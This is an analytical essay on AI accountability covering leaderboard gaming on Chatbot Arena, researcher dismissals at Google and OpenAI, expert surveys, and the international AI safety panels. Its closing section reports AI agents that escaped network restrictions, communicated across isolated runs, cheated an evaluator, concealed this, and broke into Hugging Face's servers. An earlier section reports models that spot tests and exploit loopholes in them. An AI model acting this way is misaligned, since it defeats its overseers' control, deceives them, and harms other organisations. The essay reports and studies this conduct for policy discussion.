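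The accusation about Meta also fitted an episode from a few weeks before. In early April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had reached second place, which puzzled users because the model they were using did not seem that good. Meta had probably entered a version tuned for conversation that differed from the public one, according to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, the operators wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customised model. They released more than 2,000 of its contests for anyone to inspect, added the public version to the site and promised to tighten their rules. They did this before *The Leaderboard Illusion* came out, so the credit belongs to ordinary users who complained.

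### The operators' reply

Arena disputed much of the study. In its published response, it pointed out that it had posted its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It said that larger companies submitted more because they made more models, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January. This is a fair but incomplete answer to the charge that the policy was secret. Arena also promised to state explicitly in future that developers could test several variants, which suggests that it had not been explicit before.

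Some of the disagreement was about definitions. Arena disputed the claim that open models received under 9% of the data, putting the share at 40.9%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight models, which Singh and colleagues counted separately at 29.7%, brings the total to nearly 39%, close to Arena's figure.

They differed more seriously over how much private testing inflates a score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* is inconsistent, giving about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Both figures come from a simulation, and Arena was right that they depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had to assume. Arena estimated an inflation of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. That estimate is plausible if the inflation comes only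 from luck. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high.

Arena also noted that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between them was statistical noise. That is true, but a company exploits such noise when it publishes only its best result. As for the rest of the gain, The Decoder reported the operators' view that it is a good thing if testing helps companies make models that millions of people prefer.

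Even 11 points can matter, because the models are so close together. According to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly summary of the ranking, the models in seventh to tenth place in late November 2026 were within 2 points of each other. Another 11 points would have lifted a model from joint eighteenth to about tenth. Rankings based on fixed questions have the same problem. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on one such ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the gap was too small to show that the higher-ranked model was better, even if nobody had tested variants in private.

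Yang and Chen also explain why outsiders cannot simply correct for private testing. On a fixed set of questions, similar variants tend to make the same mistakes, so testing many of them gives a company fewer chances of a lucky score than testing the same number of independent ones. In their examples, 27 related variants were equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones. The right correction depends on how many variants there were and how similar they were, and only the company knows that.

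### The rules that changed

Singh and colleagues had made five recommendations, and LMArena (2025) published revised rules on 27 May, about a month after the study appeared. The recommendations fared as follows:

- **Publish every score, including those of private variants.** LMArena did not agree to this. It continued to give private results only to the company concerned. If a company had tested more than 10 variants at once, the site would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.
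- **Limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time.** LMArena set no limit. The new rules expressly allow several variants, as far as the site has capacity.
- **Retire open and closed models at equal rates.** The new rules contain no such requirement.
- **Show models according to how uncertain their scores are.** New models do appear more often until they have 3,000 votes, but the site still favours the 10 highest-ranked models, on the grounds that visitors prefer them.
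- **List every retired model.** LMArena agreed to do so from 15 June 2025. It also undertook to release all the votes behind the public ranking from July, so that others could reproduce it.

The study almost certainly caused some of these changes, because Arena presented its plans to add the "provisional" label and mark retired models as a response to the study's recommendations. Arena acted on a preprint, and the new rules had been in force for months by the time *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared on the programme of NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. The criticism evidently did not need peer review to have an effect, perhaps because Arena could check most of the claims against its own records.

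The "provisional" label addresses luck, because 2,000 new votes will remove most of its effect. It does not stop companies from choosing the variant that best suits the site's voters, and it does not apply to a company that tests 10 variants at once. Outsiders cannot tell whether Meta or Google tested fewer variants afterwards, because the results they would need are private.

Arena has since become more open about its methods. Its ranking code is public, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the 30 April version of its rules, says the site has logged every change of method since July 2025. An October 2026 entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), for instance, describes how the site had misjudged some of the errors that AI agents make when typing commands into a computer, and how it would now score them. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model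 Evaluation*, a company must also keep a newly launched model available through its API for at least 30 days, or the model loses its place. This makes it harder to win a high rank with a model that nobody can use, though companies can still test unreleased models anonymously.

Arena's finances have changed more than its rules. It now sells evaluations, and Constantin (2026) reported in June 2026, in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, that this service was bringing in $100 million a year. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Its customers include the companies it ranks. According to the research firm Sacra, AI laboratories can pay to test unreleased models on the platform that also produces the public ranking. Arena therefore now sells private testing,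 which Singh and colleagues wanted it to restrict. That does not mean the ranking is biased, and Arena would lose much of its value if people stopped trusting it. But a strict limit on private variants would now cost Arena money, as would a requirement to publish every score. Contracts between companies and the organisations that test their models for safety raise a similar difficulty.

### Cheap requests and expensive ones

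Both audits called mainly for changes that were easy to make and easy to check. Anyone with the right photographs could test whether Microsoft had reduced its error rate, and anyone can see whether Arena publishes a list of retired models. Neither audit called for a company to stop training a model or to keep one off the market.

Within each case, the companies also seem to have mostly made the changes that burdened them least. The companies that *Gender Shades* named fixed their software within about six months, but Amazon refused to stop selling to the police until the protests of 2020 made selling more awkward than stopping. Arena agreed to publish more about how it works, but not to make the AI companies reveal their failures.

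The two audits put pressure on different kinds of organisation. *Gender Shades* compared three competitors, so each had reason to fear losing customers to the other two. *The Leaderboard Illusion* addressed its recommendations to the operator of the ranking, which had no rival of similar standing in 2025. Meta and Google, whose conduct the study had criticised, did not have to do anything. The study might have had more effect on them if customers had cared how a company got its rank, but customers can judge a chatbot by trying it.

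## Researchers who criticised their employers: Google in 2020, OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Timnit Gebru worked for Microsoft in 2018, when *Gender Shades* exposed errors in Microsoft's face software. Later that year she moved to Google, where she and Margaret Mitchell led a team on the ethics of AI. In 2020 they criticised a technology that Google's search engine relied on, and by February 2021 neither worked there. Employees can see a company's models and data far more closely than an outside auditor, but the company pays them, decides what they may publish and can dismiss them.

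### The paper on stochastic parrots

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) asked whether language models, the programs behind chatbots, could become too big. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and most of her co-authors worked for Google. The paper reviewed existing research and included no new experiments.

They were concerned about carbon emissions, and cited an estimate that designing a large model with one method had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. They were also concerned about training data. OpenAI had collected the text for its model GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were under 30. Text gathered this way overrepresents some people's views, and companies were gathering more of it than anyone could check or document.

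In "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", Bender and colleagues compared a language model to a parrot guided by probabilities. The model learns which words tend to follow which, and they argued that it strings words together without any reference to what they mean. Readers supply the meaning themselves, so they may trust fluent text that nobody is accountable for. One of the paper's examples was a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested in 2017 after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

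Bender and colleagues asked developers to weigh the costs before building a model, to collect no more data than they could document, and to put more effort into research that did not depend on ever larger models. These requests were expensive to meet and questioned the direction of the whole industry, whereas *Gender Shades* had asked companies to repair a product. In October 2020, the month Bender and colleagues submitted the paper to a conference, Google announced that it was using its language model BERT in almost every English-language search.

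### Two accounts of Gebru's departure

Google's researchers needed internal approval before they published. Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, told staff in an email that Google's reviewers had received the paper one day before the conference deadline instead of the required two weeks. He said it had gone to the conference without their comments. The reviewers later objected that it ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. In November a vice-president told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names.

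Gebru asked who had objected and exactly what the objections were. She wrote that if Google would not meet this and other conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. She also complained to an internal mailing list about the company's treatment of women and minorities. On 2 December, Google told her it was accepting her resignation immediately because her message to the mailing list was inappropriate for a manager. Gebru said she had not resigned and Google had fired her. Both sides agree on most of what happened but disagree on whether a conditional offer to leave later is a resignation. Gebru's description seems closer to the truth, since Google chose the date and refused to discuss the conditions.

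One of Dean's objections had some merit. In April 2021, Dean and other researchers, mostly from Google, calculated that the estimate of 284 tonnes was 88 times too high. But Bender and colleagues had taken the figure from a peer-reviewed paper, and nobody had published the correction when Google demanded the withdrawal. Peer reviewers normally deal with such gaps, and the conference's reviewers accepted Bender and colleagues' paper.

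The rule about two weeks' notice is an even weaker explanation. Google employees who defended Gebru reported that just under half of all papers were submitted for internal review with a day's notice or less. Reuters also found that Google had added a further review for "sensitive topics" earlier in 2020, and that a manager had told other researchers to "strike a positive tone" in a paper. The subject of Gebru's paper therefore quite likely mattered more than its lateness.

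Nearly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 other people signed a letter of protest. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised that Gebru's departure had led some staff to question their place at Google, but did not offer to take her back. Mitchell used a script to search her own email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked Mitchell's account in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company.

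On the same day, Dean announced new procedures for sensitive departures and tied part of senior managers' performance reviews to diversity goals. Google also promised its researchers a smoother review of papers by the middle of the year, with a questionnaire to help them judge a project's risk. The protest probably caused these changes, since they addressed the protesters' complaints and came within three months. The changes made the review of papers more predictable, but managers could still stop a paper.

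### What the paper changed

Google could not stop this paper because Bender and her student Angelina McMillan-Major did not work for the company. They published it in March 2021 with Gebru and Mitchell, the latter signing as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". They noted that seven people had written it and that some had removed their names because their employer required it. The conference suspended Google's sponsorship for the year. Luke Stark, a Canadian academic, made a real sacrifice by turning down a $60,000 research award from Google in protest, but the loss to the company was trivial.

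The dispute made the paper far more famous than a literature review would normally be, but it had little visible effect on how companies built models. In January 2021 Google researchers described a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, about nine times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, although it used only a fraction of them at a time. Some developers turned to smaller models in 2022 for the sake of efficiency, after DeepMind showed that a model with 70 billion parameters could outperform one with 280 billion. But DeepMind trained the smaller model on more than four times as much text, which was the opposite of what Bender and colleagues had wanted.

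BLOOM, a model that more than a thousand volunteer researchers released in 2022, is the closest to what the paper called for. They documented the sources of its training text and measured its carbon emissions. Mitchell had by then joined Hugging Face, the company that coordinated the project. The researchers trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer, so the project required no concessions from frontier companies.

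The paper's comparison of language models to parrots has held up less well than the rest of it. Language models now solve problems that no human had solved, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they only recombine what they have read. The points about data and cost do not depend on that idea, and companies had commercial reasons to ignore those points whether or not they were correct.

### Who decides what a company publishes

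A company has legitimate reasons to review its employees' papers, such as protecting trade secrets, but since 2020 researchers at several companies have described reviews that go further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI earlier in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that August about a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research on the risks of very capable AI. He said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond. Fortune (2024) also reported that Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for very capable AI, left in October 2024 and complained of increasingly restrictive limits on published research. Brundage accepted that a company needs some limits, and he thanked Sam Altman, the chief executive, for comments on a draft of his farewell post.

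In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. One former researcher said the company had blocked a paper showing that its Gemini model compared badly with competitors. It had also reportedly blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT, for fear of seeming to retaliate. The company replied that its updated rules preserved its teams' ability to publish, and a person close to the company said it did not block papers on security flaws.

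OpenAI's economists complained of something similar. *WIRED* reported in December 2025 that the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms, and that at least two members of its economics team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as OpenAI's advocate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied in a message to staff that OpenAI should discuss hard subjects but should also build solutions, because it was the company putting AI into the world. A spokesperson said that the team did rigorous work, including on where AI might cause disruption.

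Most of the sources for these reports had left the companies or would not give their names, and the companies still publish a great deal. But even an honest paper can mislead if the company has withheld others with contrary findings, just as a company's best score on Chatbot Arena does not show how the variants it tested in private performed. Withholding may also partly explain why Strauss and colleagues found so few company papers on the risks of products in use, but outsiders cannot tell how much, because they do not know which papers the companies stopped.

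### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Employees who cannot publish a criticism as research can still post it online. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

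According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon complained that the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete, though he did not call it a sham. Researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped. Coxon thought private companies should not be making such decisions alone. He gave up money to say so, leaving two months before he would have gained full rights to his stock options, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*.

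Colleagues who still worked at Anthropic agreed in public. The most senior was Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic, despite its efforts, did not "yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Anthropic did not immediately answer requests for comment. Neither Fortune's report nor *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), written more than three weeks later, mentions any action against Hubinger or any change to what Anthropic was training or planned to release. Coxon had not asked for a specific change that Anthropic could make or refuse, and by resigning he had already used his only leverage as an employee. The clearest response came from Senator Bernie Sanders, who endorsed the warning and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI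 development.

Anthropic's tolerance of Hubinger may reflect a real openness to dissent, but it also did the company little harm. Anthropic has always presented itself as taking the dangers of AI seriously, and Hubinger's posts, though alarming, fitted that image. He also gave only his opinion and revealed no secrets. Punishing the head of alignment research for candour while preparing to sell shares to the public would have harmed the company more than the posts had.

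### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Three weeks after Coxon's posts, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on its investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

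Some reports give 9 October as the date of OpenAI's announcement, but the company had confirmed the dismissals eight days earlier. Events unfolded in this order:

- **1 September:** The news site The Information described a technique behind OpenAI's new Astra model that had raised security concerns. OpenAI suspected a leak.
- **September:** OpenAI's security staff called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones.
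- **1 October:** OpenAI dismissed them. *The Wall Street Journal* broke the story, and CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) carried the company's first statement the same day. Curi's article followed on 2 October.
- **8 October:** The three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies.
- **9 October:** OpenAI answered with a second statement, on X, which many outlets reported as news of the firings.
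- **22 October:** *The Wall Street Journal* published details of the investigation.

In its second statement, OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI has not said publicly what the information was or what the researchers did with it.

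Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons for firing them. Korbak said he was told, in person and not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. OpenAI accused Wang of opening an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her access for recruiting, and that the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. All three deny being The Information's source.

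The October report in *The Wall Street Journal* makes OpenAI's side easier to understand. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises it, OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Some of them had used the messaging app Signal with messages set to disappear. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) adds that OpenAI had not approved Signal for such use but said this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Most companies would object to staff discussing confidential designs with an outsider in disappearing messages, but nobody has shown publicly that these messages contained any such designs.

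Both accounts may be partly true. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that OpenAI encouraged its safety staff to draw on independent experts, and that they followed the working norms of the time. If OpenAI had a strict written rule but let people ignore it, the three could have broken the rule while doing what their colleagues did. Google's two-week rule had worked in much the same way. A company that enforces such a rule only occasionally can choose whom to punish, and employees cannot easily tell whether it chose them because of their criticism.

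In their letter, the three describe former colleagues as afraid to speak and complain that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". They had an obvious interest in saying this, and nobody can count the warnings that employees decide not to give, but the fear is reasonable. Safety staff who work with outside evaluators have to share sensitive information, so uncertainty about the rules affects them more than most. The three also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or restricting what auditors could see. Later in October the company said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

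### What protected the critics

These researchers lost their jobs despite their reputations. Gebru was among the best-known AI ethics researchers, and Korbak, Wang and Balesni had helped start a widely supported paper on why companies should keep their models' reasoning readable. A reputation did help afterwards. Gebru founded a research institute within a year of leaving Google, with money from charitable foundations.

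Scarce skills protect some researchers more than fame does. Curi reports that competition for the best researchers has raised pay packages to hundreds of millions of dollars, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a political group that some researchers had criticised. Staff also say they helped move OpenAI towards supporting regulation, although the company attributes its positions to how fast its technology is advancing. A company can change its political positions more easily than a training run. The researchers who can demand the highest pay also mostly work on making models more capable. Safety staff may be easier to replace, or their departure may matter less to the company.

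Support from colleagues did not get Gebru, Mitchell or the three at OpenAI reinstated. It may have protected Hubinger, since Anthropic could hardly have punished one employee for agreeing with Coxon without punishing the others who agreed. Staff have had more influence when they acted together before a decision, as in the protest over Project Maven and the 2026 staff statement on the pace of AI. Colleagues outside Google were better able to protect Gebru's paper than the thousands inside were to protect her job, because Google had no authority over Bender.

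Contracts have mostly favoured the employer. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and threatened to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. Kokotajlo refused, though he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After the journalist Kelsey Piper exposed the terms, OpenAI dropped them and released former employees from their promises. This helped critics who leave, but those who stay are still bound by confidentiality rules. OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said that he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that the company had told him it fired him rather than warning him because of a memo he wrote about its poor security.

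American law offers little help, because most employers can dismiss people without giving a reason. Whistleblower laws generally protect those who report illegal conduct, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in a June 2024 open letter asking for a right to warn the public. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). Since January 2026 a California law has protected certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people in the company with the power to investigate. The listed recipients do not include evaluators such as METR or independent researchers such as Greenblatt.

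## What AI researchers agree on and the international panels that report it

A company should find it harder to dismiss a whole field than a single critic, but the field must first agree on something the company would have to act on. AI researchers agree that the technology carries serious risks, but they disagree about how large those risks are, how soon they might arrive and whether anyone should slow down because of them.

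### What researchers expect

The best-known evidence comes from a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts and its academic partners. They asked people who had published at leading AI conferences when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each person gave several dates or probabilities. The organisers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and read off the year in which the average reached 50%. They also asked how likely the long-run effect of such machines was to be extremely bad, for example human extinction.

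| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Average forecast reaches 50% | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |

About five in six people invited to take the 2023 survey did not respond, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. The organisers offered $50 for a reply, which probably drew in some people who had no strong views.

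The answers depended heavily on the wording. Some respondents in 2023 were asked when machines could do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. Their average forecast was 2116, which was 69 years later than the average for tasks, even though occupations consist of tasks and the two dates should therefore be close.

Answers about catastrophe varied less with the wording, but they differed widely between respondents. The 2023 survey had three questions about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, with median answers of 5%, 5% and 10%. The means were higher, at 14% to 19%, because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. The median for an extremely bad outcome did not change between 2016 and 2023, although the expected date moved 14 years earlier. This suggests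 that many respondents chose 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out" rather than calculating it.

Respondents agreed that research on reducing AI's risks should have a higher priority, but they were divided on whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. A company can give safety research a higher priority by hiring more researchers, but slowing progress would require it to delay a model.

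The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, published a smaller survey in March 2025. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AI with general human-level abilities. At the time, the heads of the largest AI companies were saying roughly the opposite. Companies were also changing their approaches by training models to reason at length before answering, so it is hard to say what result would prove the 76% right or wrong.

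### Forecasts that missed

Some of the older forecasts have already failed. In 2016 the median respondent thought AI would take about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American students, and about 43 years to routinely prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. By 2023 the theorem estimate had fallen to 22 years, or 2045. By 2026 AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove.

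Forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, are easier to check because they gave probabilities for a fixed date. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, subject experts gave AI an average chance of 8.6% of winning a gold medal by 2025. "Superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, gave it 2.3%. Several AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

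Experts have also been too optimistic. The 2016 respondents expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, but no robot could. They seem to have underestimated progress in language and mathematics and overestimated it in robotics.

Companies can easily cite this record in reply to any warning that rests on expert opinion. The record offers little reassurance, because the largest errors came from expecting AI to progress more slowly than it did. Still, it makes a survey median weak grounds for telling a company to stop, particularly on extinction, where nobody can check the forecasts against past cases. Experts are much more reliable when they describe what existing models do in tests.

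### Producing evidence, summarising it and agreeing on it

A survey combines people's existing opinions without showing them the evidence or having them argue with one another. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) distinguishes three jobs that scientists can do for governments: producing evidence, summarising it and forming a consensus about it.

AI researchers produce a huge amount of evidence. NeurIPS received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025. But Bommasani points out that there was still very little evidence on basic matters such as what people use the models for. Fewer people summarise evidence, and the field gives them less credit for it. He found no established procedure for reaching consensus. He wrote before the United Nations set up its AI panel, and added in a note that the panel's function was still unclear.

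The lack of a procedure matters because some laws rely on experts having already agreed. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them with methods "reflecting the state of the art", but experts have not settled which methods those are. Governments have also used the amount of computation in a training run to decide which models to regulate. A US executive order under President Biden set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Some researchers think such thresholds work if governments design them well, while others consider them a poor guide to risk.

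Bommasani takes as his model the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN established in 1988. It publishes a full assessment roughly every five years, in these steps:

- Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau of scientists chooses the authors for their expertise and for a balance of regions, sexes and disciplines.
- The authors divide into three working groups, on the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways of limiting it.
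- Each group discusses the evidence repeatedly until its members agree. They do not vote.
- Where they cannot agree, they describe the uncertainty in fixed terms. "Likely", for example, means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%.
- Outside experts and governments review the drafts.
- Governments go through the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science.

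The last step, in which governments approve the text, is slow and often tedious, but a government that has approved a sentence can hardly dispute it later in climate negotiations. The IPCC's reports informed the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. Even so, global emissions are higher than when the IPCC began, so a good procedure does not by itself restrain an industry.

Bommasani also acknowledges critics who say that the search for agreement leads the IPCC to favour outcomes it can estimate numerically over extreme ones. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A five-year cycle would also be too slow for AI.

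Bommasani proposed a lighter process at NeurIPS, which thousands of researchers already attend. It would have a permanent working group, debates at the conference and surveys of its members before and after. But NeurIPS depends heavily on the AI industry for money, and many attendees work for AI companies. Bommasani thinks rules on conflicts of interest could manage this, as they do when the conference reviews papers. That may be too hopeful, because a reviewer can step aside from one paper, but an OpenAI employee has an interest in almost every question about regulating AI.

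### The International AI Safety Report

Bommasani regarded the *International AI Safety Report* as the best summary of evidence available. Governments commissioned it in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, who had earlier signed the open letter on Amazon's face recognition. The first edition came out in January 2025, and the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026.

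More than 30 writers, working under Yoshua Bengio and two lead writers, have full control of the text of the International AI Safety Report. An advisory panel comments on the science but does not write the report. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated one panel member. The 29 countries include China but not the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based.

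Companies also review the drafts, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the industry reviewers of the second edition. The writers decide which comments to accept, so the companies have no veto, and reviewing the drafts makes it harder for them to complain afterwards about factual errors. Unlike many scientific bodies, the writers may use work that has not been peer reviewed. They judge it by its originality, its influence and how openly its authors describe their methods. Without this rule, they would have to leave out most of what researchers know about recent models.

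The contributors include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who have argued that estimates of the chance of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. Their involvement may reassure sceptics who are suspicious because Bengio has campaigned for years about the dangers of AI.

When the contributors disagree, the writers describe the range of views without trying to settle it. In the first edition, they wrote that opinion on the possibility of humans losing control of AI varied "greatly". Some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention, according to e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*. In the second edition, they likewise present a range of forecasts, with four scenarios for 2030 that run from stagnation to a sharp acceleration. This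 approach is honest, but it doesn't show how many experts hold each view.

The second edition covers evidence published before December 2025. Its main findings about risk are these:

- Testing a model before release had become harder, because models more often distinguished a test from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests.
- Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.
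- Criminals and groups associated with states were using AI in cyberattacks, though it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more.
- AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed to escape human control altogether, but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision.
- Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models in 2025. Most such measures were voluntary.

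Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations. They describe their task as giving policymakers evidence, and the advisory panel does not endorse any approach to regulation. This is reasonable because whether a risk is worth taking depends on values as well as facts, and scientists have no special authority over values. Countries as different as China, Ukraine and Saudi Arabia would also be unlikely to nominate experts to a body that told them what laws to pass. Without recommendations, however, a company can accept every finding and still not change what it does.

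### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created a second body in August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed 40 experts from all regions to three-year terms. They serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. Its donors include Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation. The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI.

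The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met in March and published its preliminary report in July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Its members describe the text as a "broad consensus" that none of them has to endorse in every detail, but they do not say who disagreed or about what. The UN does not review or approve their findings, which protects them from political interference. It also means that no government has committed itself to the report's wording, whereas governments approve the wording of the IPCC's summaries.

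The central warning of the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to the UN's page introducing it, is that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do. The report covers far more topics than the *International AI Safety Report*, including education, jobs, farming, children's rights and the many languages that AI handles badly. In Tigrinya, which some 7 to 9 million people speak, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

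The Panel reports that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Without independent testing of the kind that exists for medicines and aircraft, "assurance of safety largely depends on developer goodwill". Companies have begun to hold back models that exceed certain levels of risk, but they set those levels themselves and nobody outside verifies them. The Panel also counted more than 40 types of measure for governing AI and found that people rarely check whether these work.

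The members also acknowledge that they do not know whether AI's effect on individual tasks will add up to faster economic growth. On jobs, one study found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 15%, relative to others, in the occupations most exposed to AI, while a Danish study found almost no effect. The Panel takes this as a sign that the same technology can have different effects in different countries, though the studies may also differ in other ways.

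Like the IPCC, the Panel is supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, but it sometimes does prescribe it. Its members write that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, are a change that "demands action", and that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. UN secretary-general António Guterres, who was not bound by this restriction, told governments "do not wait" at the launch, according to UN News (2026).

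The two reports share people and sources, so they don't independently confirm each other. Bengio leads both bodies, and two other Panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*. The Panel cites that report for several of its points, including the one about developer goodwill. The two bodies do show that a varied group of experts can sign the same description of the problem. It is less clear whether the Panel has created the procedure that Bommasani found missing. Forty people reached a broad agreement in three months, but the rest of the field took no part and there was no formal way to record dissent.

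### The breach of Hugging Face

In September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* described the incident that Korbak and Balesni had helped OpenAI investigate. Between May and July, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents got past restrictions on their network access and communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. No human directed the individual steps.

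In a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Panel said the immediate lesson of these events was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. Its more serious concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Better security would deal with the first problem, but might not deal with the second if future agents can understand the safeguards and plan around them.

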